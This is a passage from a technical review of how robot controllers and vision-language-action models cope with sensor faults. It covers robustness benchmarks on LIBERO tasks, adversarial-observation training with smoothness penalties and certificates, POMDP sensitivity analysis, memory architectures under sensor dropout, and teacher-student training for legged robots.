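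| Error in reported hand position | 1 cm: 68.5% | 3 cm: 48.0% | 5 cm: 31.0% |
| Proprioception missing (share of readings) | 10%: 69.5% | 50%: 72.5% | 100%: 70.5% |

The model with the best average score fails all 200 attempts when the image is badly out of focus. Other models have different weak points. TBD-VLA succeeds about 65% of the time at every strength of motion blur, but only 0.5% of the time when it receives no proprioception. UniVLA's success rate drops to 4% at the mildest motion blur. An engineer choosing a model for a robot that shakes would find the overall score nearly useless.

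The results in the "mild" column are somewhat suspect. Pixel noise of 1% is barely visible, yet it lowers π0.5's score by 23 points, while noise five times as strong lowers it by only another 4. GR00T N1.7, TBD-VLA and AVA-VLA each lose about 30 points at the same 1% noise. Across all 22 faults, π0.5 scores between 60.5% and 76% at the mildest setting, even when the only change is a few reworded phrases in the instruction. Stranger still, it succeeds more often with five irrelevant objects added to the scene (93%) than with one (75.5%).

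Chen and colleagues do not explain this initial drop. Because it is nearly the same for every slight fault, it may come from some difference between the clean and faulted runs other than the fault itself. If so, the figure of 50% to 65% overstates the damage. The fall from mild to strong settings is more reliable evidence because it compares faulted runs with each other, and it is very large for blur and covered images.

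### A wrong reading of the hand's position

Errors in the reported position of the robot's hand did more harm than every image fault except covering part of the image. Chen and colleagues added random errors of 1, 3 or 5 cm (standard deviation), along with errors of 5, 10 or 15 degrees in the hand's orientation. On average, the models kept 39.1% of their success rate on clean inputs, with a range from 29.3% to 50.7%, compared with 32.7% when part of the image was covered.

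The camera images in these runs were intact, and LIBERO's cameras show the arm. A controller that weighted its inputs by their reliability, as a Kalman filter with the right noise settings does, would have relied less on the reported position and more on the images. The models either could not do this or did not do it well enough.

Some controllers did worse with a false reading than with none, as did the filter that kept its clear-air setting in fog. With every proprioceptive value replaced by zero, π0.5 still succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 31% when the reported hand position was off by 5 cm. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 64.5% and 16.5%. But OpenVLA-OFT, AVA-VLA and TBD-VLA nearly always failed without proprioception, and TBD-VLA did much better with the noisy readings than with none.

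Errors in the joint angles did far less harm. The strongest setting, 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), left π0.5 at 72.5%. On an arm that reaches 80 cm, an error of that size at the shoulder shifts the calculated hand position by about 4 cm, so the two faults are physically similar. One possible explanation is that the models take the hand position directly and make little use of the joint angles, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

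### When the fault begins mid-task

Both of these benchmarks alter the conditions before the robot starts to move, but real sensors also fail during a job. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of changes partway through a task, using 8,000 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair begin identically and repeat the same actions until the hand first comes close to the relevant object, normally within 18 cm. One run then continues undisturbed, while the other undergoes a lasting change. There are eight types of change, with 1,000 pairs each. Some alter the images, and others move the target or put an obstacle in the way.

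All fourteen models did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 points. Each model failed between 20.8% and 56.1% of the tasks it had completed without the change. These two measures can rank models differently. SmolVLA lost the fewest points, but only because it succeeded in just 26.1% of the undisturbed runs, and it lost the largest share of those successes.

To simulate the sudden onset of sensor noise, Zhang and colleagues added heavy speckle to the images and blacked out 8% or 16% of the picture. The losses ranged from 17.3 points for GR00T N1.7 to 67.9 for DiT4DiT, with a median of about 27. Fast-WAM fell from 43.4% to 0.3%. A sudden change in lighting lowered no model's score by more than 8 points, and several models lost nothing. Undisturbed scores are lower here than in the other benchmarks (79.7% rather than 97% for π0.5) because many of the undisturbed runs already contain altered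 scenes from LIBERO-Plus and a similar benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a camera shift is worse when it happens mid-task than when it is there from the start, using three models with 1,000 cases each.

| Model | No shift | Shifted from the start | Shifted mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

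The late shift hurt performance less than the early one in all three, probably because the robot had already covered most of the distance with a good view. X-VLA completed 106 cases both without a shift and with the late shift, but failed them with the early one. In 74 of those failures, the robot never got within 18 cm of the object.

But a fault that starts mid-task causes problems of its own. In 84 cases across the three models, the robot succeeded without a shift and with the shifted view from the start, but failed when the same shift came mid-task. VLAs usually plan several actions at once and carry them out before processing another image, so some actions after the shift are based on an outdated image. In 13 of the 84 cases, no such actions were left when the view shifted, so outdated actions can't explain every failure.

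Nor does looking more often solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of actions between looks, from 2 to 16, in four models. Success after a change stayed 11 to 23 points below success without one at every setting. X-VLA did much worse when it looked more often, succeeding after a change in 10.8% of runs with a look every 2 actions and 39.2% with a look every 16. (For this model, the number of actions planned changed along with the number carried out.)

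The comparison of early and late onset covers only camera shift, so noise and blur may follow a different pattern. For noise, one small result shows that cleaning up the images before X-VLA received them recovered 7 of the 26 points it had lost.

### Success rates that leave out the crashes

All three LIBERO benchmarks count only whether the robot completes the task. A controller that recognises bad input and stops therefore gets the same failing score as one that sweeps cups off the table. The benchmarks measure how well a controller tolerates degraded input, but not whether it responds safely. Zhang and colleagues state that they did not measure safety outcomes.

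An older study of much smaller controllers shows how much this omission can matter. Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, trained simulated robots by trial and error to reach a goal in a 10 m by 10 m maze. Inside a randomly placed square zone, either the lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) gave readings that were off by up to several metres, or the camera went black.

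The losses were large here too. Lidar noise in a 7 by 7 m zone cut the success rate from 87% to 51% for a robot trained with TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and from 83% to 35% for one trained with PPO, another standard algorithm. A camera blackout in a 3 by 3 m zone cut the success rate of the best agent, DreamerV3, from 91% to 73%.

Training with some noise seemed to help the PPO robot. Wisniewski and colleagues also plotted the outcome of each of 100 runs in the largest noise zone.

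| PPO robot | Reached the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean lidar | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| Trained with lidar noise | 49 | 51 | 0 |

Training with noise nearly doubled both successes and crashes when the lidar was degraded. The noise-trained robot also crashed more often when its lidar worked perfectly, in 31 runs out of 100 compared with 21 for the robot trained without noise. The reward penalized running out of time as much as hitting a wall, so the robot did no worse by driving on blindly and crashing than by getting stuck. If a success earns 1 point and a timeout loses 1, the noise-trained robot scores higher only if a crash loses less than about 2.7 points. A crash is much worse than that for most real vehicles, so the robot trained without noise, which got stuck instead, would be better.

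The stuck robot had never encountered noisy readings in training, and Wisniewski and colleagues think it stalled because they were so unfamiliar. Its stalling should not be taken as a sign that it recognised the fault. The camera-based PPO robot trained on clean images also stopped when its picture went black. On a map with no obstacles and a blackout around the goal, it reached the goal in 5 of 100 runs. After training with blackouts, it succeeded in 75 by driving in circles inside the dark zone, but it would have had no way to avoid obstacles there.

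### What a simulated fault stands for

Every measurement in this section comes from simulation. Chen and colleagues leave experiments on real robots to future work, and Zhang and colleagues say that transfer to physical robots needs further evaluation. Results on real robots may well differ, in either direction.

The simulated faults are simpler than real ones, so the benchmarks may understate how much controllers lose. Pixel noise drawn from a fixed Gaussian distribution is the kind Aljalbout and colleagues warn about. The fog in LIBERO-Plus is a filter on the camera image, whereas real fog can also impair other sensors. But the models tested learned LIBERO's tasks largely from clean simulated images. A model trained on real camera images, which include some blur, glare and compression, might lose less.

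The strength of each fault is also a choice. Covering part of the image is the worst fault in LIBERO-MOR, but its strongest setting hides 40% of the picture, and a scale that stopped at 10% would have produced a different ranking. A hand-position error of 5 cm is very large for a robot arm in working order. Chen and colleagues give all 22 faults equal weight and say that the overall score describes only this mixture of faults.

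Difficulty levels in LIBERO-Plus raise a different problem. Fei and colleagues graded each test case by how many of four chosen models solved it, from level 1 (all four) to level 5 (none). A curve that shows those same four models doing worse at higher levels is therefore true by construction. They also dropped cases that all or most models solved. This lowered the sensor-noise scores of nine of the ten models, though by less than 5 points. (The scores in the first table come from before this filtering.)

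Benchmarks can give different scores for the same model even when its inputs are not degraded. The same trained version of UniVLA scores 95.2% on the standard tasks in LIBERO-Plus and 79.0% in LIBERO-MOR. OpenVLA-OFT averages about 76% over the filters in LIBERO-Plus, which include out-of-focus blur up to 10 pixels wide, but scores only 1.5% in LIBERO-MOR when the blur is 4 pixels wide. Image size, the choice of cameras to blur and the time limit could each contribute. A blur tolerance measured in one set-up is therefore a poor guide to performance in another.

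Some findings are more reliable than the percentages. UniVLA is unusually sensitive to image quality in both benchmarks that include it, and in all three benchmarks, models with similar scores on clean inputs can differ widely after a fault. Small differences within a benchmark are less reliable. With 200 attempts per setting, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, which is enough to explain many of the cases in LIBERO-MOR where a model appears to improve as the fault gets stronger.

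Developers can raise a controller's scores on degraded inputs by training it on the same kinds of damage. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 altered demonstrations, and its success rate under sensor noise rose from 78.6% to 89.3%. The training filters had different settings from the test filters but were of the same general kind, so the gain shows better tolerance of these filters and is much weaker evidence that the model could handle mud on a lens.

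## Can a controller be trained or proved to tolerate a stated amount of sensor error?

Training a controller on particular kinds of damage, as Fei and colleagues did, does not guarantee that it will tolerate other kinds. A stronger result would be to show that the controller copes with every sensor error up to a stated size. Suppose a car's satellite positioning can be off by 2 m in any direction. A route that passes 1 m from a wall is then unsafe, but a test will not reveal this if the errors happen to point away from the wall.

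### The worst reading allowed

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a decision process called a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. Each true state *s* has a *perturbation set* B(s), which contains the states that the sensor may report when the true state is *s*. For the car, B(s) would contain every position within 2 m of the true one. At each step, an imaginary adversary picks the sensor reading from this set. The controller acts on that reading, but its action takes effect in the true state.

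In a POMDP, the sensor model gives each reading a fixed probability, regardless of the controller. The adversary instead picks the reading that will harm this particular controller most. In the tiger problem, if the perturbation set contains both answers, the adversary gives the wrong one every time. The perturbation set can't represent an error that is possible but rare.

For a fixed controller π, the worst-case value of each state satisfies

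Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ]

The false reading ŝ affects only the controller's choice of action, while the rewards *R* and the transition probabilities *p* depend on the true state *s*. To solve the equation, one starts with any guess for Ṽ, computes the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. This method works because the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP, in which its actions are the false readings and its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed.

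### Three states and no best controller

Finding the best controller is harder than evaluating a given one. Zhang and colleagues show why with three states arranged in a ring. In each state, the machine can stay or move on to the next. It earns 1 point for moving on from the first state or for staying in the second or third, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, a controller that sees the true state earns the maximum total of 100 from any start, by moving on from the first state and staying in the other two.

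If the sensor can report any state as any other, the adversary can reduce the reward of the controller that was optimal with a perfect sensor to zero. The adversary reports the first state as the second, so the controller stays where it should leave, and reports the other two as the first, so the controller leaves where it should stay.

| Controller | Start in first state | Start in second | Start in third |
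|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for a perfect sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An optimal controller would have to do at least as well as every other controller from every starting state. To earn 100 from the second and third states, a controller must stay put whatever the sensor reports, even if it reports the first state. But that controller would also stay put in the first state and earn nothing, whereas choosing by coin toss would earn 50 there. So no controller that acts only on the latest reading is optimal.

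Despite this result, an engineer who knows how likely each start is can still compare controllers by what they earn on average. If all three starts are equally likely, always staying earns 66.7 and tossing a coin earns 50. The result also does not apply to controllers with memory, which Zhang and colleagues suggest for future work.

### From a bound to a training penalty

Even without an optimum, it is possible to limit how much a given controller can lose. Let *D* be the largest total variation distance between the controller's action probabilities for a true state and for any allowed false reading of it. *D* is 0 if false readings never change the controller's behaviour and 1 if some false reading can change it completely. The theorem is that, in the worst-hit state,

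lost value ≤ α × D, where α = 2 [ 1 + γ ÷ (1 − γ)² ] × (largest possible reward)

The coin-tossing controller has a *D* of 0 and loses no reward, as the bound implies. For most other controllers, the bound is too loose to use. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while the total reward can't exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if *D* is below about 0.005, so no false reading may change the probability of any action by more than half a percentage point. With a discount factor of 0.9, α falls to 182 and the maximum total reward to 10, so the limit on *D* rises to about 0.055.

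The constant is so large because a single wrong action could, in principle, lose all the future reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, that is up to 100 points, and the controller could make such a mistake at any of the roughly 100 steps that matter. The product is 10,000, and slack in the proof nearly doubles it. In many real tasks the loss is smaller, since a robot can often recover from one bad step.

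The bound is more useful as a guide to training. The task fixes α, so training can only reduce *D*. Consider a controller whose action is a mean μ plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality says that *D* is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the general form of the divergence behind the reward ceiling. With one action variable, that divergence is (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² ÷ 2σ². Training can't visit every state, so Zhang and colleagues replace the worst state with a sum over the states that the robot actually visits:

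penalty = ½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² ÷ σ²

They multiply this by a chosen weight and add it to the usual training objective. This smoothness penalty pushes the network to give nearly the same action for every reading in the set. For controllers that choose from a list of actions, a similar penalty discourages any change in the top-ranked action.

The maximum inside the penalty has to be calculated separately. One way is a gradient search with some added randomness, which may miss the worst reading. The other way, *convex relaxation*, computes an upper limit on how far the network's output can move for any reading in the set. This limit may overestimate the movement but can't underestimate it.

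*D* is below 0.005 only if the mean action shifts by no more than about 1% of σ. Training does not guarantee a shift that small, so the argument for the penalty depends on experimental results.

### What the penalty achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained simulated walking robots with PPO, with and without the penalty. They allowed a sensor error of 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other two robots, in scaled sensor units. The table gives average rewards for the version that used gradient search.

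| Robot | Training | No error | Random error | Strongest of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Hopper | With penalty | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | Ordinary | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Walker2d | With penalty | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | Ordinary | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid | With penalty | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

With the penalty, all three robots did better under attack, and none did worse when there were no sensor errors. Attacking the robots during training, the more obvious remedy, failed badly. Robots attacked in half their training steps scored 174, −11 and 234 even with perfect sensors.

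On Atari games, the allowed error was 1/255 of the pixel range, a single step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. For these games, Zhang and colleagues used convex relaxation, which also let them certify individual decisions, meaning prove that the chosen action stays the same for every allowed error.

| Game | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | With penalty, clean | With penalty, attacked | Actions certified |
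|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |

An invisible change to the image caused a perfect Pong player to lose every point. The penalty removed this weakness entirely, but in the other two games it lowered scores on clean images by 12% and 6%.

In Pong the certificate covers every action in the test runs, so no allowed error could have changed their scores. If even one action is uncertified, an error at that moment could take the game to positions the test never reached, and the certificates for later frames would no longer apply. In a fourth game, RoadRunner, only 47.5% of actions were certified. Zhang and colleagues say that a guaranteed total reward is out of reach for most tasks.

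### Adversaries that learn

A controller's score under attack reflects only the attacks that were tried. The worst allowed error may do more harm, so the last column of the robot table gives an upper bound on worst-case reward but not a lower bound. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) narrowed the gap between the attacks tried and the worst case by training the adversary. Because the adversary's task is an ordinary MDP, they gave it its own network and trained it by reinforcement learning. The method treats the controller as part of the adversary's environment and needs no access to the controller's internals.

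The learned adversary was much stronger on two simulated running robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. The best earlier attack brought them to a halt and cut their reward to less than a tenth of normal. The learned adversary made them run backwards and earn large negative rewards. It also lowered the scores of robots trained with the smoothness penalty.

A second kind of weakness appears in a small grid of squares with a target and several traps. The controller is a table listing the best move for each square, and the adversary may report a neighbouring square instead of the true one. These false reports can repeatedly send the controller into a trap. The controller has no network, so making a network smoother would not fix this weakness. It comes from choosing moves without allowing for false readings.

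Zhang and colleagues therefore alternate between training the adversary against the current controller and training the controller against the current adversary. On four simulated tasks, this method sometimes beat the smoothness penalty, and combining the two gave the best results they reported. A controller with memory was also more robust than one without.

These scores all measure reward, and an unsafe controller can still earn a high reward. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu et al., 2023) studied controllers that must also keep a separate safety measure, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. It found that an adversary that tries to *raise* the reward can be very effective at making the controller unsafe. For example, if a car earns reward for progress, false readings of an empty road may make it go faster, which increases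 both its reward and its risk of a crash.

### Training a robot arm on its worst faults

Developers usually train vision-language-action models on recorded demonstrations, so there is no simulator in which to train an adversary. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to such recordings by altering the image that goes with a recorded action and training the model to produce the same action anyway. A selection algorithm chooses among several kinds of alteration, favouring those that raise the training error most, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. A gradient search also adds a small worst-case change to the pixels, and another part of the training protects against errors in the robot's movements.

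The table gives success rates on LIBERO for π0 and for the same model after this training.

| Condition | π0 | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Gaussian pixel noise | 51.4% | 93.8% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 93.8% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 95.5% |
| Colour changes | 61.7% | 69.5% |
| Rotated image | 73.3% | 94.4% |
| Shifted image | 74.6% | 92.7% |

Average success over the six image faults rose from 63% to 90%, while success on clean images fell by half a percentage point. Training on altered inputs accounts for almost all of the gain, since a version without it averaged 62%. The selection algorithm also matters, since a version without it averaged only 76%.

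The gain is much less certain for faults that the training did not include. Guo and colleagues report that the model had not encountered external forces on the arm, and under those forces success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. An external force is not a sensor fault, so the comparison is imperfect, but the result gives no reason to expect a 30-point gain on an unfamiliar sensor fault.

They also tested a real arm with disturbances to its images, instructions, movements and surroundings. On one task, with 25 training demonstrations, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of disturbed trials and RobustVLA in 92.5%. With 100 demonstrations, the figures were 65% and 95%, so more data closed part of the gap. Both models always succeeded without disturbances. The image faults were still digital filters applied to pictures from a real camera, rather than physical faults such as dirt on the lens. The method has no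 certificate, so the evidence for it is these success rates.

### How far can the sensor drift?

An engineer often can't say in advance how much a sensor will deteriorate, which makes it hard to choose a perturbation set. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) instead start with a finished controller and a minimum acceptable value, and compute how far the sensor model can change before the controller's value might fall below that minimum. They call this the *Policy Observation Robustness Problem*.

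The analysis starts from the sensor model that the designer assumed. A deviation of δ lets the probability of each reading in each state rise or fall by up to δ, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. The controller's tolerance is the largest δ for which its value stays above the minimum under every sensor model in this range. Unlike a perturbation set, this range can describe errors that become more frequent without becoming certain.

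The problem has two variants. In the *sticky* variant, the sensor switches to a single wrong model and keeps it, as a camera might after being knocked. In the *non-sticky* variant, the error probabilities may also depend on everything that has happened so far, so errors can occur when the controller is most vulnerable to them. The non-sticky variant includes every sticky case, so its δ is never larger than the sticky δ and can be used as a cautious estimate of it.

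The algorithm, Robust Interval Search, works by repeated halving:

1. Compute the controller's value with the assumed sensor model.
2. Take the δ halfway between the largest value known to be safe and the smallest known to be unsafe. At the start these are 0 and 1, unless even 1 turns out to be safe.
3. Find the worst sensor model within that δ, and the controller's value under it.
4. Mark the δ as safe or unsafe, and return to step 2 until the two limits are close enough.

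Bisection works because a larger δ only adds sensor models to the range, so the worst-case value can't improve. Narrowing the answer to one part in ten million takes 24 halvings.

Step 3 is the hard part. Kraske and colleagues analyse controllers with a fixed number of memory nodes. Each node prescribes an action, and the next reading determines the next node. The rule for the tiger problem, to listen until one side has a lead of two, has this form. For the non-sticky variant, the algorithm tracks every combination of true state and memory node. It splits each time step in two. First the world moves with its known probabilities, then the reading arrives with the altered ones. The worst sensor model shifts as much probability as δ allows towards readings that lead to bad nodes. Kraske and colleagues prove that tracking nodes gives the same answer as tracking complete histories, of which there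 would be far too many.

The computing time for the non-sticky variant grows polynomially with problem size. In the sticky variant, the same error probabilities must apply at every node, so the choices interact and the time can grow exponentially. The non-sticky algorithm handled a chain of 1.5 million states in about half an hour, while the sticky one ran out of memory on a six-step version of the tiger problem.

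The tiger problem is very sensitive to sensor error. A δ of 0.015, which lowers the accuracy of listening from 85% to 83.5%, reduces the controller's value by a quarter, and a δ of 0.047 reduces it by 85%. In a problem where a robot searches a five-by-five grid for valuable rocks, δ must reach 0.71 to cause the same loss of a quarter, and no sensor model in the allowed range reduces the controller's value by more than 35%. As with the lava problem, sensitivity depends a lot on how well the controller can do without its sensor.

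The two variants often give nearly the same answer. They differ for a simplified planetary rover that measures the size and texture of sand before deciding whether to cross it. If the rover may lose 10% of its value, the tolerable δ is 0.108 in the sticky variant and 0.101 in the non-sticky one.

Another example compares two rules for inspecting parts, one designed for a machine that is right 99% of the time and the other for a machine that is right about 90% of the time. Each rule lets through roughly one faulty part in a hundred when used with the machine it was designed for. The second rule tolerates much more inaccuracy, up to the point where about half the faulty parts may pass. This fits Doyle's advice to design a filter for more noise than there is.

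The method needs a complete POMDP and a controller with a finite number of memory nodes, so it does not apply directly to a network that reads camera images. It also assumes that readings with zero probability in the original model stay impossible. For example, if the designer gave a black image zero probability, the analysis does not cover a camera that fails and outputs black images.

### Worst cases and natural faults

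A perturbation set's main advantage is requiring no assumption about what causes the error. It covers bias, drift and errors correlated over time, provided they stay inside the set. A set of 2 m either way around the gap to the car ahead would also cover the delayed reading in the earlier example. Training on Gaussian noise of fixed size gives no comparable assurance about the irregular errors that Aljalbout and colleagues describe.

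The guarantee no longer holds once a reading falls outside the set. If the distance sensor's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m, about one reading in 22 is more than 2 m off even in clear air, rising to about three in four in the earlier fog example, where the standard deviation is 6 m. The engineer can enlarge the set, but the controller can then infer less from each reading. If a black image is an allowed reading in every state, the worst case is a black image at every step, and no controller can be guaranteed a higher reward than a blind one would get.

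A worst-case test can also be far too pessimistic. In the walking-robot experiments, under the same limit on error size, random errors reduced the ordinary controllers' reward by at most 8%, while the strongest attacks reduced it by 77% to 83%. Natural faults probably fall somewhere between. A constant bias does more harm than random noise of the same size, but mud does not land on exactly the most harmful pixels. An engineer who expects only natural faults may therefore give up performance, such as the 12% lost to the penalty in Freeway, for protection that the robot will never need.

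Smoothness can throw away information that the controller needs, depending on the set of allowed readings. A distant traffic light covers few pixels, but changing it from red to green alters them by much more than 1/255, so a controller trained to ignore changes of 1/255 can still tell the two apart. If the set allows any tenth of the image to be covered, the same picture, with the light hidden, is an allowed reading for both red and green. A controller that had to act alike on all allowed readings would then treat red and green alike. The lower clean scores in Freeway and BankHeist may be a mild form of this, though Zhang and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Humanoid's clean score rose by 26%, so smoothness can also help a network learn.

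Training a controller to tolerate sensor error may also make it worse at detecting that error. Guo and colleagues justify their method by arguing that corrupting an image doesn't change the true state, so it shouldn't change the best action either. That holds if the controller can still determine the state, but a controller that has lost information may need to act differently, as in the tiger problem. A network trained to take the same action on foggy images as on clear ones learns to keep its speed in fog, and success rates like LIBERO's would not reveal the problem.

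## Can a controller infer from memory what its sensors no longer show?

A network trained to tolerate bad images still has only the latest image. If a cyclist has just disappeared behind a lorry, a controller with memory can also use the images from a second earlier, when the cyclist was still visible. Similarly, the alternating controller in Spaan's toy problem used its last action to tell apart two states that looked identical.

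A controller can make exact use of past observations by computing a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible current states. A learned controller usually stores some numbers instead, and training adjusts what it stores according to whether the resulting actions earn reward or match a teacher's. These numbers may come to serve the same purpose as a belief, but training doesn't require them to be correct probabilities, or probabilities at all.

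### Three kinds of memory

A *recurrent network* carries a fixed-length list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. In a common design, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), each number changes by

hₜ = (1 − uₜ) × hₜ₋₁ + uₜ × cₜ

where *c* is a proposed new value and *u*, between 0 and 1, is how much of it to accept. The network computes both from the new reading and the old state. This is the same kind of weighted average as in the Kalman filter, with *u* in place of the weight *K*. A well-trained GRU could hold *u* near 0 while a sensor is out and so keep its last good estimate. But the filter calculates its weight from stated noise levels, whereas the GRU has to learn one from whatever faults its training contained.

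*State-space models* also carry a hidden state, but they update it with a linear rule, which makes training on long sequences fast. In one of the simplest, the linear recurrent unit (LRU), each stored number shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. With a factor of 0.9, a number loses 88% of its size in 20 steps, but with 0.999 it loses only 2%. The factor is the same whether the sensor is working or has failed. In some newer models, such as Mamba, the factor depends on the input.

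A *transformer* can store the most recent observations themselves in a fixed-size buffer. It recalculates the weight of each observation at every step, so it can ignore gaps and still make full use of the last good reading. This ability ends abruptly when an outage lasts longer than the buffer, because the buffer then contains no good readings.

Long outages are harder for all three, partly because uncertainty grows without new readings, and no design can prevent that. Suppose the car from the first section loses its distance sensor when its estimate of the gap has a typical error of 2 m, and the difference in speed between the two cars is uncertain by 1 m per second. After one second without a reading, the typical error is √(2² + 1²), or 2.2 m. After five seconds it is 5.4 m, and after ten it is 10.2 m. Remembering the last reading perfectly doesn't prevent this growth, because the car ahead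 may have moved since. Many networks will do worse than this limit, since they learn to bridge long outages only if their training includes some.

### Sensors that flicker

*When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis et al., 2026) compared these kinds of memory on four simulated robots: a running "cheetah", a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". Each network was trained with PPO for a million steps, once for each of eight random seeds.

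The faults come from a process with two layers. Each sensor has its own probability of failing and recovering at every step, and so does each of three groups of sensors, as if the sensors in a group shared a cable. A sensor delivers a reading only when both it and its group are working. A single sensor fails with probability 1% and recovers with probability 90%, while a group fails with probability 55% and recovers with probability 90%. In the long run, each sensor works for a share of the time equal to

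[0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.01)] × [0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.55)] = 0.61

| Network | What it keeps | Result with failing sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Nothing | Largest losses on average, especially for the hopper and the walker |
| GRU, LRU, LinOSS (a second state-space model) | A hidden state | Occasionally a little better than no memory, more often a larger share of very poor runs |
| Gated Transformer-XL | A short memory passed on through gates | Much like the recurrent networks |
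| UniTS | Recent observations, with attention over time separate for each variable | Poor throughout, even with working sensors |
| Transformer | Recent observations, with all variables together | Highest median on all four robots |

When all the sensors worked, the memoryless network often did best. A network with memory has more to learn, and memory helps little if the current observation already contains what the controller needs.

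Vogt-Lowell and colleagues attribute the transformer's lead to its direct access to past readings, whereas a recurrent network must carry them forward through an update suited to regular input. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate this effect from other possible causes. All the networks used the same default PPO settings, and those with memory were trained on segments of only 16 steps, so a GRU might have done better with settings chosen for it.

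The faults are also brief, though the paper describes them as persistent. A failed group has a 90% chance of working again at the next step, while a working group has only a 45% chance of staying up. Nine group outages in ten therefore last a single step, and the average is 1.1 steps. If groups were down the same 38% of the time but failed independently at every step, outages would average 1.6 steps. The networks also received a flag for every missing value, so they never had to work out which readings to ignore. The experiment is good evidence that a transformer can bridge brief, labelled gaps in simulation, but little evidence that it could cope with a camera that stays dirty for a minute.

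### What persistence does to the guarantee

The same paper proves a limit on how much reward the faults can cost. Let *S* be the total loss over time, with later losses discounted by γ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

S ≤ μ + C × min{ √[2τ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (1 − γ²)] + (4/3) τ ln(2 ÷ δ), 1 ÷ (1 − γ) }

and the average loss μ satisfies

μ ≤ [A × B ÷ (1 − γ)] × Σᵢ (1 − wᵢ) hᵢ

*A* measures how strongly the controller's actions respond to a change in the observation, and *B* measures how strongly future reward responds to a change in the action. *wᵢ* is the share of time that sensor *i* works, and *hᵢ* is the average size of its reading. *C* is *A* × *B* times the sum of the largest possible readings. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps after which the current pattern of faults no longer helps predict later ones.

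A smoother controller has a smaller *A* and so a smaller possible loss, which is also the reasoning behind the smoothness penalty in the previous section. The limit on the average loss depends on the sensor's total downtime but not on the length of each outage, so many brief dropouts give the same limit as one long outage with the same total. That makes sense for the controllers the theorem covers, which act only on the latest observation and are equally blind at each missing step. A controller with memory may work almost normally through a one-step gap and still fail in a long one, so the theorem does not describe the transformer that won the comparison.

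The theorem's bound depends on how long faults last through τ. If τ depends on the fault process alone, the paper's approximate formula gives about 1.5 steps for the faults in the experiment. With γ at 0.99 and 95% confidence, the expression that multiplies *C* is then about 31, compared with a maximum of 100. If the groups instead failed with probability 0.6% and recovered with probability 1% at each step, they would still be working about 62% of the time, but outages would last 100 steps on average and τ would rise to about 87. The expression would then reach its maximum, and the theorem would guarantee nothing better than the worst possible loss at every step.

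The proof also assumes that faults are independent of the robot's situation, but real faults often depend on it. For example, a low sun blinds a car's camera only when the car faces the sun.

### Learning from a teacher that sees everything

A controller trained by reinforcement learning has to learn how to act and what to remember at the same time, which can be slow. Researchers commonly train walking robots with *privileged training* instead. The standard example is the controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The procedure has four steps.

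1. In simulation, PPO trains a *teacher* that receives the exact height of the ground around each foot, the friction, the contact forces and any pushes on the body. With all this information, the teacher needs no elaborate memory.
2. A *student* with a recurrent network gets only what the real robot would have, namely proprioception and a map of ground heights, which the simulator corrupts. In 60% of the episodes the map has ordinary noise. In 30% it has large offsets, like those caused by soft ground or an error in the robot's estimated position, and in 10% the noise is so large that the map is useless.
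3. The student walks around the simulated terrain. At every step, training penalizes the squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's action in the same state. A second penalty requires the student to reconstruct the true heights, friction and forces from its hidden state.
4. The finished student goes onto the real robot without further training.

The reconstruction penalty pushes the hidden state towards a belief, because the student has to combine a corrupted map with what its feet have sensed over the preceding steps to recover the true ground. However, the student reconstructs only a single estimate, without a measure of its uncertainty.

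### What the teacher never has to do

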